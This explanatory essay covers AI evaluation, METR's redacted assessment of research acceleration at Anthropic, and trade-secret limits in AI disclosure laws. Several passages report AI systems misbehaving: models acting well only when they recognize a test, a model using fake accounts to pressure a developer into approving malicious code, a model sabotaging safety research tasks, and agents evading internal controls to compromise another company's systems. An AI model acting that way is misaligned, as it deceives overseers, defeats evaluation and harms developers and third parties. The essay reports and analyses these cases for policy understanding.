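An AI model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do this, but a language model may learn to do it without anyone intending it, because it can read. It may infer that a situation is artificial from an implausible company name or a password left in an obvious place. The code may also contain no equivalent of Volkswagen's stored curves for an inspector to find.

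Suppose a model recognizes 80% of test scenarios and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the scenarios it takes to be real. Testers will see misbehavior in 1% of tests, one-fifth of the rate they should expect in real use.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during one of the AI Security Institute's evaluations, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Anthropic and the institute both found it the most aggressive model they had tested. Newer models behaved better, but the two organizations disagreed about whether this was because training had improved or because the models detected that they were being evaluated.

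Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its safety case that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. In the September system card, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

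Test results can also go out of date quickly, because developers keep changing their models, sometimes without changing the name. Epoch AI found that some critics who thought Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5 were relying on tests of an early version, which was indeed about as good as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners had received a much stronger one. The AI Security Institute's first results, in April, were apparently for the early version too. In May, the institute reported that a newer version had captured the 32-step network in six of ten attempts, up from three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts is a small sample, and two equally good versions could easily differ this much by chance. But the newer version also completed a second simulated network, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

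Developers also set the conditions under which outsiders can test. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that blocked many questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Depending on the settings, the user got either a refusal or an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how this affected a test of graduate-level science questions run by the testing company Vals AI. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, but 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. The older model had therefore correctly answered about 38% of the questions.

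Both figures are accurate. The higher one is closer to what a customer would get with the older model as a backup, and the lower one shows how much Fable 5 would answer by itself. Neither measures what Fable 5 could do without the filters, which a regulator worried about biological weapons would most want to know.

Anthropic also required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, refused to submit its private questions on those terms, so it did not run its verified test. Anthropic may have needed the records to investigate misuse, but the foundation had good reason to worry, because a leaked question is of little use in later tests.

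### The model Britain could not test

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the AI Security Institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that, according to the Financial Times, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic gave no public reason at the time. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that the company's announcement said only that the model was available to a set of US organizations and that it was working with the US government to expand access.

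A likely reason emerged on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Officials wanted to make sure US systems were secure first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). One official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Yet the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, so either US officials had already reviewed that model or they had not applied the policy consistently.

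The institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic had published that result in its own system card, and it let METR, an independent evaluator based in the United States, test the new model. The White House's request is therefore a more convincing explanation of why Anthropic avoided the institute than a wish to hide bad results. The request also has little to do with trade secrecy, since Anthropic had shared earlier models with the institute.

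The decision still removed an experienced tester. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called it a "worrying precedent" and said the institute had more capacity than its US counterpart. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. California could block sales of Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained their emissions, but the British institute had no comparable power over Anthropic.

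In October, the White House reversed its position. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

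## METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

Testing a released model cannot show how much AI is speeding up the research behind the next one. That speedup depends on how a company's staff work and on models the public has never used. The speedup matters for safety because a company that uses AI to build better AI may have less time to notice problems between one model and the next.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, tried to measure this speed-up from inside Anthropic. It published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

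### Eleven weeks of access

METR devoted the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the assessment from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units in which companies measure and bill for model use), which it used mostly for data analysis.

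METR called the access "unprecedented", as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The access included figures on the main stages of training, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports, however, that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. METR therefore relied on scores that Anthropic had recorded. The EPA had similarly relied on Volkswagen's descriptions of its emission controls, though METR also saw internal data and could question the researchers who understood it. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion.

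### About twice the earlier rate

METR judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR said that 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised it, and not everyone on the team shared the majority's view. AP (2026) described the finding more broadly, reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

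Much of the public evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Epoch AI designed the original, and Anthropic maintains its own version. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025, then repeated the analysis in other ways.

| Estimate | Recent rate as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 |
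| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Main analysis with different assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis including all developers' models | 1.4 |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate can be as low as 1.1 or as high as 2.9, and METR said most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

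The ratio also depends on the earlier rate. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterward, which gives a ratio of 1.9. If the earlier period was unusually slow for Anthropic and its normal pace was closer to 13 points, the same recent progress would give a ratio of about 1.5. METR listed an unusually slow earlier period among the reasons its estimate might be too high. To explain the lower figure of 1.4, it suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

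Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old pace. Scores from newer, unreleased models make a lasting change in pace look more likely, but outsiders cannot test those models to confirm the scores.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably contributed a lot in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as the biggest of these. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

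Those employees also answered informal emoji polls about how much the best internal model helped them. On average, they said it made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and even if the answer were accurate, the overall gain could be much smaller. Suppose an experiment takes five days of programming and five days of waiting for a model to train. If AI makes the programming 12 times faster, it takes less than half a day, but the wait is still five days, so the whole experiment finishes only about 1.8 times as fast.

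AI can also help researchers run more experiments. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

### What Anthropic removed

The terms of the assessment allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but could share much less of the evidence for them.

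| Evidence | Could METR describe it publicly? |
|---|---|
| Growth in the benchmark index, with alternative analyses | Yes |
| Employees' remarks and poll answers | Yes, in part |
| Key intermediate measures | No |
| Estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing power) | No |
| Details of bottlenecks and forecasts | No |

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

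This is a better reason than Theranos or Roche gave. Some of the evidence for the claim would show a rival which methods had helped Anthropic most and what was slowing it down, and the rival could direct its own researchers accordingly. Publishing the details might also speed up the development that worries METR, which is a safety reason to withhold them.

Because of the redactions, readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", in its own words. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about what to make of it. Readers must therefore trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty, whereas a single clear measurement would only require honest reporting. Competent reviewers can disagree about ambiguous evidence, as American and European drug regulators did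 over Tamiflu.

Mowshowitz infers that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the published evidence. That may be right, but outside readers can't check. The problem is worst for predictions. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. A government deciding how urgently to act would want that analysis more than the benchmark scores.

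### Two versions of one risk report

METR also read two versions of Anthropic's report on its own risks. In the public version, released in August 2026, Anthropic said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic also said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

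Anthropic was less definite in private. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the unpublished version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the unpublished version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

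The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but hid how close that estimate was to two. If a company's estimate is 1.97, with errors equally likely in either direction and a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true figure exceeds two is about 46%. Anthropic would have put the chance lower if it thought its estimate was probably too high, but readers of the public version could not have known that the question was open.

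The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of risk. In a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by Mowshowitz).

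METR's November estimate of about two does not by itself refute Anthropic's August statement, because the two figures have different baselines. Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI, while METR compared Anthropic's progress with an earlier period, when staff already had some help from AI. If progress has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, progress without that extra help would be 1.2 times the old rate, so the extra help would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Counting the help staff already had before October 2025 would bring the figure closer to two.

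Anthropic could have redacted the private wording, but it let METR publish the comparison. This is some evidence that it was not using redactions mainly to avoid embarrassment. Still, the public did not learn how close the estimate was until nearly three months after the original report, and only because an outside evaluator had read both versions.

### Who controls the published evidence

Earlier in the year, METR had published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a large assessment of the risk that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could lose control of AI agents they used internally. METR stated that, except where noted, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

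The subject probably explains much of the difference. A competitor would learn little about training a better model from how well a company supervises its agents, but could learn a lot from a study of why the company's research is speeding up. A regulator should therefore expect more redactions on the pace of progress, even from a company that has been open about other risks.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the negotiations.

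The companies worried that published findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working in their offices could take information to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The ban would reduce the risk of leaks but could make it harder to compare companies, which METR had done in the spring. Another person told Reuters that the information companies guard most closely can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, while OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information.

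Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it was commercially sensitive and some could help malicious actors. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, but Anthropic could still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

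METR's assessment fits Amodei's promise only if "editorial control" means control over the conclusions. METR chose its own methods and wrote its own conclusions, whereas Evolv heavily edited the public report on its scanner. METR also told readers where important evidence was missing. But Anthropic decided which evidence readers could see, and they have little basis for disputing a conclusion without the evidence behind it.

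### How independent METR is

Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

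One member of METR's team for the November assessment had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this conflict of interest, and a colleague who had no such conflict reviewed that person's work.

METR is more financially independent. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, apart from significant free use of their models, and that it cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its supporters committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, so it does not need fees from the companies it assesses.

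Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. METR meets the financial criterion, but it cannot carry out a study like this one unless a developer gives it access. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

METR has so far criticized Anthropic without losing its access. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on this same subject. METR thought the staff survey Anthropic cited provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also faulted the overall argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. For an *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR a private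 document with the survey questions and some results from its internal monitoring. That August, Anthropic gave METR access to far more of its records.

This is encouraging, but outsiders see only the criticisms METR chose to publish. They cannot tell whether it softened others or avoided requests it expected Anthropic to refuse. The risk could grow as more evaluators enter the field, because a developer that chooses its own evaluators can favor less demanding ones.

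*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity in September, proposes publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Cotra argued that if evaluators publish only a general verdict, outsiders can hardly tell whether they investigated well, and that other scientists should have to trust evaluators to be honest but not to get every difficult judgment right. Cotra thought the Anthropic assessment fell well short of this standard, whereas METR's earlier investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face had come fairly close, because a careful reader could interpret its findings about as well as Cotra could.

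### Parliament asks for the full report

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic to request the unredacted report and ask about the basis for the redactions.

In a letter on December 4, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused to disclose the missing information (White, 2026). White broadly accepted METR's conclusions but said the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. White conceded that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

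White also mentioned a new essay in which Amodei proposed principles for AI safety legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. Officials could not enforce such a limit without measuring the speed, and to do that they would probably need the kind of evidence that Anthropic was withholding from the committee.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked to see the report in confidence. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that it could still be shown to a committee doing "essential scrutiny". He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

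White had explained in the letter why publishing the material could help competitors, but not why the committee could not read it privately. METR's staff had already seen it under confidentiality terms. Anthropic might reasonably worry that a parliamentary committee would leak the material, or doubt that politicians could interpret ambiguous technical data without expert help. But it could address those concerns by limiting who reads the report and letting the committee bring in technical advisers. The committee could then judge whether the hidden evidence supported METR's conclusions, and whether Anthropic had redacted more than it needed to.

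Byrne requested the confidential copy by December 11. As of December 5, Anthropic had not publicly replied. Mowshowitz has backed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

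## How current law treats AI developers' trade secrets

Anthropic gave METR its access voluntarily, but laws in California, New York and the European Union require some disclosures. Some of the information goes to the public and some to officials, and three of the four main laws explicitly protect trade secrets.

| Law | Status on December 5, 2026 | What the public gets | What only officials get |
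|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Safety framework | Incident reports |
| EU AI Act (rules for general-purpose models) | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Summary of training data | Technical documents, incident reports and access to the model on demand |
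| California, AB 2013 | In force since January 2026, under challenge in court | Summary of training data | Nothing further |

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

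A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model gives expert help with a weapon, such as a biological weapon, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

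When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It does not have to hire an outside evaluator, and it can publish the summaries in a system card.

The developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A rule like this would have helped the Cochrane reviewers, who did not notice at first that Roche had sent them incomplete reports.

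However, a developer can often leave a detail out of a summary instead of redacting it, and then it does not have to explain the omission to readers. The main limit on such omissions is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's public statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research would probably qualify for this exception, since it matched the company's central estimate.

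California officials receive more information than the public. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The public cannot obtain these documents through a public-records request. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual report of anonymized and combined information about incidents. It may also pass incident reports to the legislature after considering any risk to trade secrets, so a California committee could receive the kind of documents that Byrne's committee had to request from the company.

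With one exception, California's definition of an incident requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in July 2026 that rogue AI agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. If nobody was hurt and the damage was below $1 billion, California could require a report only if the agents' behavior fit the exception.

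Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, each penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and may redact trade secrets from it. New York's public-records law will not apply to the incident reports they file.

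The biggest difference is that New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A short deadline gives officials a chance to act while an incident is still unfolding, but the first report may say little more than that something went wrong. New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

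### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives officials much stronger powers to examine secrets. The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on the model's design, training and testing, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Companies that build products on the model get a shorter set of documents, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

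The public gets a summary of the training data. In July 2025 the AI Office issued a template for this summary, in which a developer names its large public datasets and lists the top 10% of the website domains it scraped, ranked by how much it took from each. The developer does not have to list individual works or disclose exactly how it combined its data, which is probably worth more to a rival.

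The Act sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations to have. That threshold is a tenth of California's. Developers of these models must test them for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks and report serious incidents without undue delay.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and further information. If these are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the source code. Article 93 lets the Commission order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Britain's AI Security Institute has no such powers.

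The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or supplying misleading information. It has been able to use these powers since August 2, 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only strictly necessary information, must keep it secure, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The AI Office also has no general duty to publish the reports it receives. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, publishes many of the trial reports that drug companies submit. A European official may therefore learn that an AI developer's claim is weak but not be free to publish the evidence.

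### Trade secrets as property

American disclosure laws face a constitutional limit that European ones do not. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that a trade secret can be property. Monsanto sued after Congress allowed the EPA to publish much of the health, safety and environmental data that the company had submitted to register its pesticides.

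The Court asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed over the data:

- Before October 1972, the law did not promise to keep such data secret, so publishing it would not be a taking.
- From then until September 1978, the law promised confidentiality for data that a company had marked as trade secrets. Publishing those secrets could be a taking.
- After September 1978, Monsanto knew that the EPA could publish its data and submitted it anyway in order to sell pesticides. Publishing this data would not be a taking.

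Even for the middle period, the Court did not stop the EPA from publishing. It left Monsanto to seek compensation afterward.

In a footnote, the Court added that a trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives over competitors. If published data reveals that a pesticide has harmful side effects and customers stop buying it, the lost sales are not a taking of a trade secret. The Court thus roughly separated evidence about how a product performs from information about how to make it. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not claim compensation for customers it lost after publishing a high failure rate, but it might have a claim if the published test also showed a rival how to build a better model.

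In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court for the First Circuit read property rights more broadly. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients and let the state publish the lists if doing so "could reduce risks to public health". The court held that this was an unconstitutional taking. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) reports that no one had promised the companies secrecy, but the court found they could reasonably expect it because American law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients secret.

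Both sides of a dispute over an AI disclosure law could draw on these two decisions. A developer that trains a model after the law takes effect knows its terms, as Monsanto did after 1978. But Monsanto received a registration in exchange for its data, whereas an AI developer generally needs no license to sell a chatbot. Under the lead opinion in *Philip Morris*, permission to sell an ordinary legal product is not a comparable benefit. That decision does not bind courts in California or New York, which are in other federal circuits.

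### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, brought the first major test of these arguments for AI. It sued on December 29, 2025, to block AB 2013, a California law that took effect three days later. AB 2013 makes developers of generative AI publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering 12 topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, how the developer cleaned them, and whether they contain copyrighted, personal or synthetic data. The law applies to models released since 2022.

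xAI argued that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" for developing similar models, as Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes its motion. A competitor could indeed learn from a detailed description of a dataset. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general summaries, and if the state accepts those, xAI would struggle to show that compliance destroys secrets, argues Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. xAI itself posted a short summary the day after it sued, which it said revealed no trade secrets.

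In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes how he dealt with each of xAI's constitutional claims.

On the taking of property, Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not identified any of its own specifically enough. xAI had acknowledged that many developers use overlapping data, and it did not allege that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the order as finding that xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry were not enough. European courts asked for similar detail when drug companies tried to keep clinical trial reports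 secret.

xAI's free-speech claim was closer. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare products. California therefore had to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary, an easier test than the strict standard xAI wanted. Bernal found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win this argument, but xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

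xAI also called the law too vague, since it does not define terms such as "dataset". Bernal was unconvinced, partly because the company had used the word throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

The ruling did not settle whether AB 2013 is constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker stresses in *When Courts Become the Regulator*. xAI may still produce evidence about specific secrets, and Sokhansanj thinks the law's application to older models could strengthen its claim, because companies built those models before they knew about the duty to disclose. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In July, Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute filed a brief for transparency, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that the largest technology companies control what the public can learn about AI systems. xAI asked the appeals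 court on November 18 to reverse Bernal's order, and the court had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

The same appeals court recently let California enforce part of its climate disclosure laws, which requires companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. But it temporarily blocked the requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risks, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A summary of training data looks more like the first kind of disclosure, because it describes what a company has done. SB 53's summaries of catastrophic risk involve predictions and judgment, so a challenger might try to compare them with the financial-risk reports. However, SB 53 is harder to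 attack as a taking because it lets developers redact trade secrets, a type of provision Sokhansanj calls a "safety valve".

### Whether redactions could empty the laws

Allowing developers to redact trade secrets could hide the information that the public most needs. Hattingh, a legal scholar writing shortly before California's governor signed SB 53, warned that bills in four states would let developers redact anything they considered a trade secret. Even a justified redaction can hide an important fact. If a developer invented an efficient safety test that a competitor could reproduce from a one-sentence description, the developer could lawfully remove the whole description, and outsiders would have no way to judge whether the test was any good.

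Developers can also claim trade secrecy for information that does not qualify. Few trade secrecy claims reach a court, so a company with an embarrassing result has some reason to call it a trade secret and wait for a challenge.

Hattingh proposed barring developers from using trade secrecy to withhold information that the public reasonably needs to understand catastrophic risks and how the company manages them. Developers could still withhold it for national security or public safety reasons. They would also send their redactions to the state's attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the company's case. Both ideas have precedent in federal rules on hazardous chemicals, which make companies justify their secrecy claims and let members of the public petition for a challenge.

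SB 53 adopted neither. The developer must keep its unredacted document, but the law does not expressly give any office the power to demand it. The attorney general could probably obtain it through an investigation or a lawsuit, but would first need a reason for suspicion. The developer's required explanation of its redactions can provide one. For example, a developer would invite questions by citing trade secrecy to remove a bare failure rate, but not to remove details of its training methods.

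Delaying limits on trade secrecy could make them harder to impose later. Under *Monsanto*, a company's rights depend partly on what it could reasonably expect when it created or handed over the information. Hattingh fears that developers will come to expect secrecy if laws always defer to it, and that they will then cite this expectation against stricter laws. A state can reduce this risk by announcing early that trade secret protection has limits.

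Developers also have legitimate concerns about disclosure. Full details of how a model's safeguards work could help someone defeat them, and a list of the dangerous questions it answers could help someone build a weapon. Hattingh's proposal would not require companies to publish either, because it limits only redactions justified by commercial advantage. The concern about helping rivals is harder to dismiss, because the proposal would sometimes require a company to publish facts that, like the hidden parts of METR's assessment, matter both to safety and to competitors.

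The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026) puts more weight on verification by the state. It argues that SB 53 rightly relies on developers, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, but that government bodies need to be able to check their claims. It urges California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The state also has to decide how detailed the published frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

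Carnegie also wants California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The present law looks weakest here, because a report that research is speeding up does not by itself describe a risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage. A developer might therefore argue that it does not have to send one.

This field is small. By the time Carnegie published the report, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another had moved to the California office that receives the incident reports, and a member of its advisory group had joined OpenAI. The state needs people who understand the technology, but many of them will have worked, or will hope to work, for the companies they check.

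### Powers that do not depend on AI law

No federal law in the United States generally requires developers to disclose dangerous behavior by their models. Merken and Scarcella point out that a company that finds alarming behavior in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public if the behavior has caused no data breach, consumer harm or loss to investors. Members of Congress have proposed a reporting duty, but older laws apply in the meantime. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Federal prosecutors can bring fraud charges over false claims, as they did against the founder of Nate.

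The Federal Trade Commission can use the law it applied to Evolv against AI developers that make false claims about a model's safeguards, and perhaps against those that hide known dangers. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had also demanded testimony from people at other AI companies, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

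A company cannot refuse an FTC subpoena just because the answer contains trade secrets, but federal law restricts the commission from making those secrets public. The FTC can therefore compare a developer's public claims with its private records. Voluntary evaluators need the developer's permission to do this. The FTC's powers are still a poor substitute for regular reporting, because the commission investigates particular companies when it has a reason to, and a deception case needs a misleading statement or omission. A developer that makes only vague promises about safety gives the FTC less to disprove. The subpoenas do not show that either company broke the law.

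### Employees who report secrets

Employees can often tell an agency what it needs to ask for. But the federal immunity that came too late for Theranos's employees covers only reports of suspected violations of law, so it may not protect someone at an AI company who reports a serious danger that involves no such violation.

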